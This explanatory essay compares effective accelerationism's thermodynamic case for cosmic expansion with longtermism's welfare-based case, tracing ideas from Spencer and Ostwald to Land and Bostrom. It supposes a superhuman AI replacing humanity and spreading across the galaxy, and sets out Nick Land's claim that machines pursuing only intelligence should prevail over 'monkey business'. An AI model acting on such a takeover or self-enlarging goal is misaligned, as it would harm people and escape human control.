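# Entropy or welfare: why effective accelerationists and longtermists value cosmic expansion, and what follows for AI risk

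## What the two accounts say and the ideas they rest on

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. People in both camps hope that civilisation will one day spread beyond Earth and draw on the energy of other stars. The founders of e/acc argue from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, which they believe favours systems that use more and more energy. Longtermists mostly want expansion for the sake of the good lives that people, or other beings, could live there.

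Effective accelerationists and longtermists both favor expansion when it brings a great many flourishing people with it. They disagree about cases where energy use grows and nobody benefits. Suppose that an AI system far more capable than humans replaces humanity, builds copies of itself around one star after another, and fills the galaxy with its machinery after some millions of years. The system has no experiences, so nothing ever pleases or hurts it. Has anything of value been gained or lost?

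Most longtermists would call this a nearly total loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to inspire them, compared a society of this kind to a Disneyland with no children. The e/acc answer is less clear. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded the movement, proposes to measure progress by energy use, and by that measure the galaxy has done very well. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2023, he argues that physical energy is an objective measure that people cannot easily game. Yet the manifesto he co-wrote, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, has no praise for an unconscious galaxy. In it, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) hope to carry consciousness to the stars, and they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They do not say what we should think if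 that forecast is wrong and the zombies win.

### The two movements

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Verdon, a Canadian who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs computing hardware around thermodynamics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the tweet of May 2022 in which he introduced e/acc; the manifesto followed on 10 July. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023, while bayeslord, whom Verdon calls his co-founder, remained anonymous. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Verdon regards that movement as an opponent. His argument runs from the physics of energy through life and intelligence to free markets, and concludes that we should speed the whole process up. He was still using the physics in mid-2026, when he gave an interview on the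 physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, in which the chapter on the "physics framework" runs for more than twenty minutes.

Accelerationists often state their ambition in terms of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. As Verdon explains to Fridman, a Type I civilisation produces as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, a Type II civilisation uses the Sun's entire output, and a Type III civilisation does the same for a galaxy. The scale is logarithmic, so each step multiplies the power many times. The unconscious machines in the example would be at Type III. It would still be unfair to call e/acc's founders indifferent to people, because an early post of theirs, which Fridman reads aloud, lists human flourishing among the movement's goals, just after energy and before artificial general intelligence and interstellar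 transport.

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word "longtermism" around 2017. The usual case for it is that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. MacAskill distinguishes the claim that the long-term future is *a* key priority from "strong" longtermism, on which it is *the* key priority. Longtermists of either kind broadly have two aims, to make sure there is a future and to make it better. They therefore worry about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential, and many of them count advanced AI among the gravest.

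### Entropy, free energy and a block of ice

If a kilogram of ice at 0 °C sits on a table in a kitchen at 20 °C, heat flows from the air into the ice, and the ice melts. Nobody has ever seen a puddle in a warm kitchen freeze by itself while the air grew warmer. That would also conserve energy, so something else must rule it out.

Melted ice doesn't refreeze in a warm kitchen because of the number of ways molecules can be arranged. In an ice crystal every molecule has its place, whereas in the liquid the molecules can be almost anywhere, so far more microscopic arrangements look to us like a litre of water than like a block of ice. Entropy measures how many arrangements fit what we observe. It also has a practical definition in terms of heat: when heat *Q* flows slowly into something at absolute temperature *T*, its entropy rises by *Q*/*T*. OpenStax's *15.6 Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*,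 a chapter of a college physics textbook, works out the case of the ice. Melting a kilogram takes 334,000 joules at 273 kelvin, so the ice gains about 1,223 joules per kelvin of entropy. The kitchen gives up the same heat at 293 kelvin, so it loses only about 1,140 joules per kelvin, and the total rises by about 83.

That is an example of the second law of thermodynamics. On average, entropy does not fall in an isolated system, which is one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything outside it. The law holds only on average because molecules move at random, so entropy can briefly fall in a system of a handful of molecules, though it will not in one as large as a kilogram of ice.

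The rise in entropy comes with a loss of useful work. An ideal engine running between the warm kitchen and the cold ice could have turned about 23,000 of those 334,000 joules into work, enough to lift an adult more than thirty metres. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work ("free" in the sense of available). When the ice melts on the table, all 334,000 joules still exist, but the chance to get work from them is permanently lost. Dissipation is the degrading of free energy into heat, and it produces entropy. According to OpenStax, the lost work equals the entropy produced times the lowest temperature in use, which here is 83 joules per kelvin times 273 kelvin, or about 23,000 joules. Once the meltwater has also warmed to 20 °C, no engine can extract work from the water and the kitchen. When this condition extends to the whole universe, physicists call it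 the heat death of the universe.

Order can still appear locally. If you put the water in the freezer, its entropy drops by the 1,223 joules per kelvin that it gained. The freezer uses electricity to push heat out through the coils at the back, both the heat from the water and the heat from its own motor. Total entropy can't fall, so the kitchen must receive at least 358,000 joules, and a real freezer gives off a good deal more. The kitchen's entropy therefore rises by more than the ice tray's falls. In the same way, plants and animals keep their bodies highly structured by taking in sunlight or food and giving off heat. The Earth as a whole takes in energy from the hot Sun and sheds it into cold space, so evolution is consistent with the laws of physics.

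Verdon goes further. He points out to Fridman that we produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass, and infers that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that the growth of life helps it do so. The second law alone does not support that inference, since it allows things like freezers to exist without predicting that they will. To explain why the universe would favor the growth of life, Verdon relies on dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside energy source can develop structures shaped by a history of absorbing and dissipating that energy.

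### Welfare, and whose

Longtermists who object to the empty galaxy rely on a different idea, welfare or well-being, which means what is ultimately good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A galaxy of silent machinery might similarly have some grandeur, but it would not be good for anyone.

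Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists think it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick challenged this view by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while you were plugged in and doing nothing. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Desire theorists can explain the refusal, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by plugging in. But their theory faces a problem made famous by John Rawls, who described a brilliant mathematician whose overriding desire is to count blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. It is hard to believe that this life is the best one for her simply because she wants it. Objective list theorists therefore hold that particular goods, such as knowledge and friendship, improve a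 life whether or not the person wants them, which their critics find elitist. On a hybrid view, these goods improve a life only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

These theories tend to agree about ordinary human lives but diverge over the unconscious AI. Hedonism implies that the AI has no welfare. But a system that pursues goals across a galaxy arguably has desires of a sort, which it fulfills on an enormous scale. It also acquires knowledge and clearly achieves things. To deny it welfare, a desire theorist or a list theorist has to add that nothing benefits a being that feels nothing, which some philosophers accept and others reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions AI as something whose life might go well or badly. The judgment that the galaxy has lost nearly everything thus rests on the widely shared assumption that welfare requires experience.

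Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well the lives in it go. For a welfarist, a Vermeer painting makes a world no better if there is no one to see it. Welfarism leaves open how to compare outcomes that contain different people, or different numbers of them. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so every additional good life is a gain. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create a life is no loss.

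An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the total view and the person-affecting view are. In two possible futures, the same ten billion people live out good lives, each with a welfare of 50. In one future nobody comes after them, and in the other a trillion more people do, also with a welfare of 50 each. On the total view, the longer future is about a hundred times better (50.5 trillion against 0.5 trillion). On the person-affecting view, the two futures are equally good, because the ten billion fare the same in both and people who never exist lose nothing. If an AI takes over by killing everyone alive, that is bad on both views. If it waits until the last generation has died of old age, childless and content, there is little to regret on the person-affecting view, but almost all of the value is still missing on the total view.

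Many longtermists accept the total view, which gives them a reason for expansion superficially similar to Verdon's. Whether one adds up welfare or energy, the total is larger for a populated galaxy than for a populated planet. But longtermists do not have to accept the total view or believe that only welfare matters. The definition of longtermism refers to influencing the future *positively* and leaves open what counts as positive, so someone who valued knowledge or beauty for their own sake could accept it. Ord, for example, offers an argument that does not depend on adding up welfare. He argues that earlier generations worked and made sacrifices for those who came after, and that we owe it to them to do the same for later generations.

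### Tendency, prudence and goodness

Someone who says that the universe has a direction may mean that something tends to happen, that it is wise to go along with it, or that it is good. These claims are only loosely connected, as melting ice shows. Ice in a warm kitchen tends to melt. Whether it is wise to let it melt depends on what you want and what it costs to keep it frozen, and freezers are cheap enough that most households use one. Whether the melting is good depends on whether ice or water is worth more to somebody, which can't be determined by measuring the temperature.

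Verdon makes claims about tendency, prudence and goodness in the same interview without saying when he moves from one to another. He makes a claim about tendency when he says that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". When Fridman wonders whether we should distrust anyone who reduces civilisation to an equation, Verdon appeals to prudence and compares thermodynamics to gravity, which you may disbelieve but had better obey. Elsewhere he makes a claim about goodness, saying that the process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going". He combines tendency and goodness when he tells Fridman that by the laws of physics the future "is going to be better and grander statistically". Physics might conceivably support "grander", but calling the future "better" requires a premise about value.

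The comparison with gravity supports Verdon's advice less than it seems to. Everyone is subject to gravity, yet people can still climb stairs and fly. To argue that following a tendency is prudent, Verdon would have to show that resisting it is hopeless or not worthwhile. He does not think the future is fixed, since he tells Fridman that we are not on "stiff rails" and that the statement is only statistical. So people still have choices, and we can still ask what they should choose.

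A reader who commented beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* objected to the step from what the universe tends to do to what is good. The reader gave the example of a mother with cancer whose doctor refuses to treat her because it is the "will of the universe" that she should die and return her nutrients to the soil. A defender of e/acc could answer that hospitals are also a product of a growing, energy-hungry civilisation, so the will of the universe favours treatment. But tumours and hospitals both capture free energy, so the defender needs a further reason to side with the hospital. The defender could add that a cured patient will use more energy than a dead one. That supports treatment, but few patients would recognise it as the reason to treat them.

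Longtermists also make claims about tendencies, but they are less inclined to trust those tendencies. MacAskill warns against expecting moral values to improve by default. For example, he thinks the abolition of slavery might easily not have happened, because according to the historical work he relies on, slavery was still hugely profitable when people turned against it.

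## Energy and entropy as guides to conduct before 2022

### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer trusted tendencies far more than MacAskill does. He believed that everything from the solar system to industry developed through one process, in which matter draws together, motion dissipates, and a uniform, disorganised mass becomes an organised whole with many different parts. He thought human conduct was evolving too, and judged it partly by whether it helped this process along.

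His harshest application of the idea concerned the poor. The philosopher Clément Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, quotes a passage from 1851 in which Spencer describes society as "constantly excreting its unhealthy, imbecile, slow, vacillating, faithless members". Public relief, Spencer thought, stops the purification and encourages the "reckless and incompetent" to multiply. As fact, he claimed that hardship weeds out the weak and that relief keeps them going. As advice, he told the state not to interfere. (He wrote this eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, so he can't have taken it from there.)

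The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked this way of reasoning in "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He pointed out that evolution produced our cruel impulses as well as our kind ones. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", so we cannot choose between them by appealing to nature. He also thought the word "fittest" misled people, because it sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. Finally, he argued that people can live together only if they restrain the self-assertion that the struggle for existence rewards, and concluded that social progress means "a checking of the cosmic process at every step". In an introduction he added a year later, he compared society to a garden, which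 lasts only as long as somebody weeds it.

Huxley admitted that the gardener evolved too. This makes his talk of combating the cosmic process rather loose, since human sympathy is as natural as human greed. But his point about the thief requires only that nature supply both. Neither he nor Spencer could get from biology the judgment that sympathy is better than greed.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "good" cannot be defined in natural terms. If "good" meant "more evolved", then asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved, and nobody who understood the words could doubt the answer. But people who understand the words do doubt it, so the question is open, and Moore concluded that "good" and "more evolved" differ in meaning. The question stays just as open if we replace "more evolved"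 with "uses more energy" or "produces more entropy". Spencer was one of Moore's main targets, though Moore noticed that Spencer wavered. In places Spencer wrote that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain, which makes pleasure the standard and evolution at most a guide to it.

Naturalists, who think that goodness is part of the natural world, have a good answer to part of this. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. In 1750 someone could sensibly have wondered whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it is. So Moore's argument counts against claims about what the word "good" means, but goodness could still turn out to be a natural property. Anyone who claims to have discovered this needs evidence. Chemists could explain water's behavior by its composition, and someone who identifies goodness with a thermodynamic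 property would similarly have to use that property to explain why kindness and knowledge are good.

Vidal replies differently. He notes that the ban on deriving "ought" from "is" goes back to David Hume rather than Moore, and that Hume chiefly complained of writers who took this step without justifying it. Vidal thinks we will all take it anyway, so the issue is how to do it well. He argues that humans need biodiversity, so we should promote it, and he doubts that anyone would challenge this. Few would, because readers silently add the premise that human needs matter. Once that premise is stated, the inference commits no fallacy. Anyone who wants to derive a duty from the physics of energy also needs a premise, and if it is that energy serves human needs, then the duty is based on welfare.

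### Ostwald's imperative

Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, hoped to find a rule of conduct in physics. In the translation Vidal gives, Ostwald's energetic imperative of 1912 reads, "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it". Its factual basis is the second law of thermodynamics, and its advice is to be thrifty.

Ostwald applied the rule very widely. Antonia Majaca's *How Much Fascism in the Maximum Power Principle?* (2026) describes his larger doctrine, energetics, as the belief that every process, living or social, can be measured in energy alone. Ostwald condemned war as a waste of energy and supported an international language that would spare people the work of translation. In October 1914, however, he joined 92 other German intellectuals in signing a manifesto that defended Germany's conduct of the war. His imperative did little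 to rule this out, because it leaves "the best use" undefined. A litre of petrol loses the same free energy in an ambulance as in a racing car, so we cannot say which driver wasted it without knowing what the energy was for.

### Lotka's law of energy flow

*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's 1886 observation that living things compete for low entropy, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot Sun to the cold Earth. He said they do not compete for energy itself, since any warm object is full of it. Alfred Lotka, who had attended Ostwald's classes in Leipzig, built a theory of evolution on this observation.

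Lotka's *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) starts from the premise that organisms have an advantage if they are good at capturing available energy and using it to preserve their species. At first, such organisms may only take energy from their competitors, which leaves the total flow through living things unchanged. But if there is sunlight or food that no organism yet uses, one that can use it will multiply, and the total flow will increase. The flow can grow because there is more living matter, or because the same amount goes through the cycle of growth and consumption more quickly.

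Lotka illustrated the second possibility with American farming. The country's crops supplied about 137 trillion kilocalories a year, enough for 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvested twice a year, the average amount of wheat standing in the fields would stay the same, but the land could feed twice as many people. If the population grew to match, twice as much energy would flow through the people and their crops. Lotka concluded that selection tends to increase the flow of energy through the living world as far as constraints allow.

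Lotka qualified this conclusion. Selection can only act on the types that variation produces, so a law of selection is not necessarily a law of evolution. He thought suitable types would probably appear eventually, because so many kinds of organism are possible, but he called this an element of uncertainty. He also admitted that nobody had yet established what "compatible with the constraints" meant. This is a serious gap, because if we can't identify the constraints in advance, we can attribute any shortfall in energy flow to some constraint. The physicist and urban scientist Luís Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics", but Lotka claimed less than this. Organisms need free energy as a matter of physics, while the rest of the argument depends on biological assumptions about heredity,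 variation and competition.

Lotka also did not say that evolution maximises entropy. A grass fire dissipates energy faster than a herd of cattle grazing the same field, but none of the fire's energy goes into preserving a species. According to *What did Lotka really say?* (Sciubba, 2011), Lotka was thinking of available energy throughout, and his principle becomes one of maximum or minimum entropy production only under rather stringent extra conditions, which differ between the two. *The Entropy of Entropy* even says that Lotka's papers tend to ignore the formation of entropy. His principle also concerns organisms that reproduce and compete, whereas England proposed dissipative adaptation for driven matter in general.

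Lotka gave no advice in the paper. He thought it now appeared probable that humans, by making the wheel of life both larger and faster, were "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature", which they could do without encouragement.

### From law to policy

The American ecologist Howard Odum turned Lotka's idea into a general rule about systems. He and Richard Pinkerton published a formal version in 1955, and he named it the maximum power principle in 1971. According to this principle, open systems with a steady supply of energy, such as reefs, cities or economies, tend to organise themselves to draw in and use energy as fast as they can. "Power" here means useful work per second, and the arrangement that maximises it is seldom the most efficient.

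A 12-volt battery that stores 72 watt-hours and has an internal resistance of 1 ohm shows why. Whenever current flows, this resistance turns some of the energy to heat inside the battery. A motor with a resistance of 9 ohms receives about 13 watts for five hours, which is 90 per cent of the stored energy. A motor with a resistance of 1 ohm receives 36 watts, the most the battery can deliver to any motor. But the battery then lasts only one hour, and half of its energy turns to heat inside it. If you connect the terminals with a thick piece of wire, the battery gives off heat at 144 watts, is flat in half an hour and does no useful work.

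Ostwald's rule favours the 9-ohm motor, which gets the most total work out of the battery. The maximum power principle predicts that the 1-ohm motor will win if speed decides the contest. Someone who wanted to produce entropy as fast as possible would choose the wire, and could still agree with followers of the other two ideas on every measurement.

Some people who believed that the most powerful system wins concluded that societies should try to be powerful. An article on net energy in *Mother Earth News*, an American magazine, states that societies compete for economic survival "by Lotka's principle" and that the first requirement for survival is to maximise their opportunities to gain inflowing power. This advice is conditional on a society wanting to survive among competitors. The article is also cautious about growth, warning that net reserves of fossil fuels, after subtracting the energy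 needed to extract them, are much smaller than the gross figures on which people base their hopes of further growth.

Majaca argues that this whole tradition has a violent political side, in which two habits she calls counting and clearing work together. Counting puts everything, living or not, on a single scale of energy. Clearing removes the people and customs that stand between those doing the counting and the resource. Her main historical case is Enewetak, a Pacific atoll where Howard Odum and his brother Eugene surveyed a coral reef in 1954. They measured oxygen in the water as it flowed onto and off the reef, and took the daytime gain as the reef's production and the nighttime loss as its consumption. For that they needed a reef with a clear boundary, which is hard to draw where people fish and eat the catch ashore. Nobody was fishing at Enewetak because the US Navy had moved the inhabitants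 away seven years earlier so that the United States could test nuclear weapons there. The Navy took them to the small atoll of Ujelang, where they came close to starving.

Majaca finds the same counting in a remark that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made in New Delhi in February 2026. Altman defended AI's electricity use by comparing it with all the energy it takes to raise and educate a human. She objects that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, that a child and a server belong on one scale.

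The story of Enewetak does not show that the Odums measured the oxygen wrongly, or that the maximum power principle is false. Majaca also overstates the principle when she writes that the winner is the system that "burns the most", since by that rule the battery with the wire across its terminals would win. And the 1922 paper contains no imperative, although she presents Lotka as the man who carried Ostwald's moral programme into biology. Her criticism is stronger where people use energy as a measure of worth. Lotka wrote of an "unutilized residue of matter and available energy", and in a biological argument the phrase is harmless enough. But a planner who sees inhabited land as an unutilised residue has decided that the inhabitants' use of it doesn't count, which no energy measurement could establish.

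### Thermoethics

Robert Freitas, an American writer on technology, arrived at nearly the opposite rule to the one in *Mother Earth News*. He wanted rules for a first meeting between humans and extraterrestrials. Ernst Fasan had earlier based such rules on Kant's ethics, but Freitas (1979) objected in *Xenology* that Kant recognised only rational and non-rational beings and made no allowance for minds of a higher order than ours. Freitas started instead from entropy, which is the same everywhere. He called the result thermoethics, and its main principle is that all living beings should act "so as to minimize the total entropy of the universe".

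From this Freitas derived three duties, in order of priority: to avoid destroying order, to preserve it, and to create more of it. He treated information as a kind of order, so he thought a civilisation should guard its knowledge on behalf of the whole living universe. It followed that beings that create more order have greater rights, and deeper responsibilities, than beings that create less. Under one of his more specific rules, a race should "willingly submit" to what a more orderly race does to it, provided that the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. Another permits a race to commit suicide on similar terms. The calculation does not depend on whether the more orderly race enjoys its existence or has any experiences.

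Freitas's principle also has a problem with its physics. He seems to have assumed that more local order means less total entropy, which is not true in general. Living things create order by producing more entropy elsewhere, as the freezer does by heating the kitchen. They can keep the total increase small, but often the surest way to do that would be to build less. Yet Freitas describes the mission of life as "building the maximum complexity" into the available matter and energy, which would take a great deal of building.

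Vidal revived thermoethics in 2013 and traced it back to Ostwald. He thinks its great merit is that it assumes nothing about what a living being is made of, so it could apply to humans, machines and aliens. On this view, killing is wrong because it destroys the organisation of trillions of cells, and burning a library is wrong because it destroys knowledge. In a later paper, *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal complain that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights applies only to humans and would not help us decide whether we may annihilate a planet teeming with alien life.

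Vidal then uses Ostwald's rule against wasting free energy to argue for expansion into space. He takes his figures from David Criswell, who estimated in 1985 that industrial nations used about 20 kilowatts per person. The Sun sends about 81 million gigawatts per living person into cold space, roughly four trillion times as much. By that rule, this is by far the largest waste within our reach, and Vidal concludes that we ought to go to the stars and use their light for "intelligent work".

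He sees some of the difficulties. Revolutions and natural catastrophes destroy order but sometimes clear the way for something better, and people living through one can't tell how it will turn out. So he supplements thermoethics with values from evolution and from the development of individuals and societies, and finally names the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process as the ultimate good. This leaves Moore's question open, because an evolutionary process could continue forever among creatures that suffer throughout.

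### Opposite commands from the same physics

By the time e/acc appeared, people had drawn opposite rules of conduct from the same science. Ostwald and Vidal told us to conserve free energy, and Freitas told us to keep entropy low, while the followers of Lotka and Odum told us to capture energy and use it quickly. They could all accept the second law of thermodynamics, because the fact that free energy runs down can be a reason either to save it for later or to capture it before someone else does.

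Ostwald himself held views of both kinds. Besides the imperative, he stated as a law of nature that, of all possible energy transformations, the one that takes place brings about the greatest transformation in a given time. Lotka mentions this law but thought it had no general validity. Ostwald could consistently hold both that energy transformations follow this law and that people should be thrifty with energy, because how nature tends to behave implies little about how people should act. Herrmann-Pillath (2025) takes a similar position in *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics*. He builds on Lotka's principle and describes evolution as producing entropy at an increasing rate, yet he advises us to choose whichever available option produces the least.

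Lotka had suggested when each strategy works. While preparing his paper, he came across a book in which the biologist James Johnstone argued that life *slows* the increase of entropy, because plants store energy and selection weeds out wasteful activity in animals. Lotka replied that the first animals to arrive in a world of plants must have sped up dissipation. But he found the two views compatible. The most economical organism has the advantage where the supply of energy is fixed, but where there are untapped sources, the advantage eventually goes to whichever of two equally economical species is better at reaching them. So even someone who wants only to win has to know which situation she is in before she can use physics as a guide, and someone who wants other things as well has to know what she would have to give up to win.

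### Land and the intelligence that wants more of itself

The British philosopher Nick Land, whose work e/acc's founders drew on, gave intelligence the role that Ostwald had given energy. His essay "Meltdown", which *Epoch Magazine* dates to 1994, begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" (quoted in Hickman 2014, *Technocapitalism*). Land had in mind a loop in which companies buy machines to make money and spend the profits on better machines, which speed up trade, research and the design of further machines. As the loop speeds up, markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" and governments lose control of events. For Land, this loop drives modern history more than any inventor or investor does, and capitalism becomes an intelligence that improves itself.

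The feedback is real. Chipmakers, for example, use computers to design chips. But this doesn't show that the loop is a mind or has a purpose, and "Meltdown" offers more imagery than argument for that claim. A forest fire also feeds on its own heat until the wood is gone, without having a mind or a purpose.

Land argued more directly in blog posts of the 2010s, where he attacked the orthogonality thesis. This thesis, which Bostrom made well known, says that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about paperclips. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that nearly any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, to be efficient and inventive, and to acquire resources. Most people who write about these drives regard them as means to other ends. In "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at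 length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land replies that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that everything animals want for its own sake began as a means to survival and then outgrew its function.

Land considers the drive to greater intelligence the most stable, because a machine that becomes more intelligent also becomes better at increasing its intelligence. Having paperclips, by contrast, does not help a machine get more of them. Land expects a machine that pursues only intelligence to outcompete any rival that spends part of its effort on something else, and in this sense he thinks intelligence is the only goal that sustains itself.

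But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips also has reason to become more intelligent, because it could then make far more of them. It could improve itself as fast as its rival for as long as that was useful, then turn to paperclips once it was safe to do so. Land's argument therefore requires competition so fierce and lasting that anyone who used intelligence for anything except gaining more of it would lose. A singleton, a single authority with no serious rival, could use its intelligence for other goals without that risk.

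In another post, "Will-to-Think", Land imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" to tell us what is right. He argues that if Gandhi refuses, he must have thought about it, and so he already relies on the intelligence he is refusing to improve. But Gandhi has more options than Land allows. He could look for a slower or safer way of becoming more intelligent, or first try to work out which changes in his values would count as learning and which as damage. He can also trust thought as a way of finding out what matters without believing that it is the only thing that matters.

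Pollack grants that our values may all have evolved as means of spreading our genes. He answers that if nature contains no higher purposes, it contains none that favour intelligence either, and he may choose his own goals, such as the health and happiness of human societies. Land calls such merely human concerns "monkey business" and is prepared to let them disappear as intelligence grows.

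## How longtermists came to value the far future by the welfare in it

### Parfit's comparison

Ten years before Land wrote "Meltdown", the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what happens to human beings might matter more than almost anyone supposed. He compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. He thinks most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believes the second difference is much greater. The surviving 1 per cent would have been nearly 50 million people in 1984, and their descendants could have rebuilt. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so if its whole possible history lasted a day, we would still be in the first second.

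Classical utilitarians would agree with Parfit, because they add up happiness and nearly all possible happiness lies in the future. Parfit also expects agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about science, art and progress towards a just world, since the greatest achievements of these kinds are probably still to come. So there was a reason besides welfare to value the far future from the start. But it is a better reason for surviving than for spreading, because scientists and artists on a single planet could achieve a great deal in a billion years, whereas a sum of happiness keeps rising with every planet that happy people settle.

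### From lost entropy to lost lives

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, supposes in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002) that an advanced civilisation would want as many "observer-moments" (short stretches of somebody's experience) as possible. He asks how many we lose, as the universe runs down, by putting off the settlement of the Local Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that includes our own.

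The stars in the supercluster give off at least as much light as a trillion Suns, or about 10⁴⁸ joules a century. Ćirković assumes that a civilisation could use a tenth of this energy for computing. Processing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower in colder surroundings. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, a tenth of the starlight would be enough to process about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. He allows 10²³ bits for each human being and concludes that every century of delay loses 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes.

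Ćirković took the figure of 10²³ bits from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who meant it as the information a person processes in a moment of consciousness, about a second long. A lifetime has more than two billion seconds, so Ćirković's method actually gives about 10³⁷ lifetimes. The calculation does not depend on whether any of these people are glad to be alive.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) cites Ćirković's estimate and opens with the same loss. Bostrom writes that suns are lighting and heating empty rooms, and that our "common endowment of negentropy" (roughly, the universe's remaining stock of low entropy) is turning into entropy on a cosmic scale. He calls this a waste because an advanced civilisation could have used these resources to support beings with worthwhile lives. Starlight ends up as heat whether it falls on an empty planet or powers a city. Bostrom counts the entropy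 as a loss in both cases, but in the city the starlight has also supported worthwhile lives.

He thought Ćirković's estimate assumed far too much about how efficiently anyone could use the energy, so he made his own from computing power:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and a planet-sized computer drawing on a star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Together they could perform 10⁵⁵.
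- A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at once.
- If each life lasts a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, which makes roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second. Bostrom rounds this to 10²⁹.

Simulated people might feel nothing or be impossible to create, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological people, with ten billion living around each star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) fewer lives. He does not care much about the exact numbers, only that they are huge. Even ten trillion is over a thousand times the number of people now on Earth.

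### Why safety comes before speed

So far, Bostrom's argument favors haste, and an accelerationist could use it too. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives. But people might never settle it at all, and Bostrom argues that for utilitarians this danger matters far more than delay.

Suppose a settled supercluster would last a billion years and produce the same amount of welfare each year. Adding one percentage point to our chance of settling it would then add as much expected welfare as ten million years of settlement, which is 1 per cent of the total. If we were otherwise certain to succeed, a delay of ten million years would lose about the same amount. Since we are not certain, a delay of that length would lose less, and we could accept a longer one. If our chance were only 50 per cent, we could accept a delay of almost twenty million years for the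 extra percentage point. Bostrom says only "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for billions of years.

People can realistically delay technology by years or decades. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about one in a hundred million. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians can simplify their goal of maximising expected welfare to "Minimize existential risk!". But the calculation does not show whether slowing down makes us safer. If a slower civilisation were more likely to destroy itself before it left Earth, the same calculation would favour speed. Much of the later argument about applying it to AI is therefore about whether slowing down or speeding up is more dangerous.

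Bostrom's conclusion depends on three assumptions about value: future lives are worth living, one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy, and welfare doesn't count for less because it comes later. He thinks the first is likely to hold for any civilisation able to settle other stars. He allows readers to take a broader view of welfare that includes friendship, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, or to hold that some goods, such as diversity, add less as the population grows.

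He also says his conclusion holds even if the future is discounted somewhat, but this is true only if the discount rate is tiny or shrinks with time. At a steady 1 per cent a year, 10⁴³ lives ten thousand years from now would count for less than one life today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) admit in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that their own argument would fail at even a modest rate. They have a good reason to reject such rates, which they and Thornley give in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*: the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Few people think, for example, that a child's pain matters less because the child will be born in 2300.

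Person-affecting views lead to a different result. If no one alive in 2003 lives to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive then. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease, so a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should take extinction very seriously but need not make preventing it the top priority.

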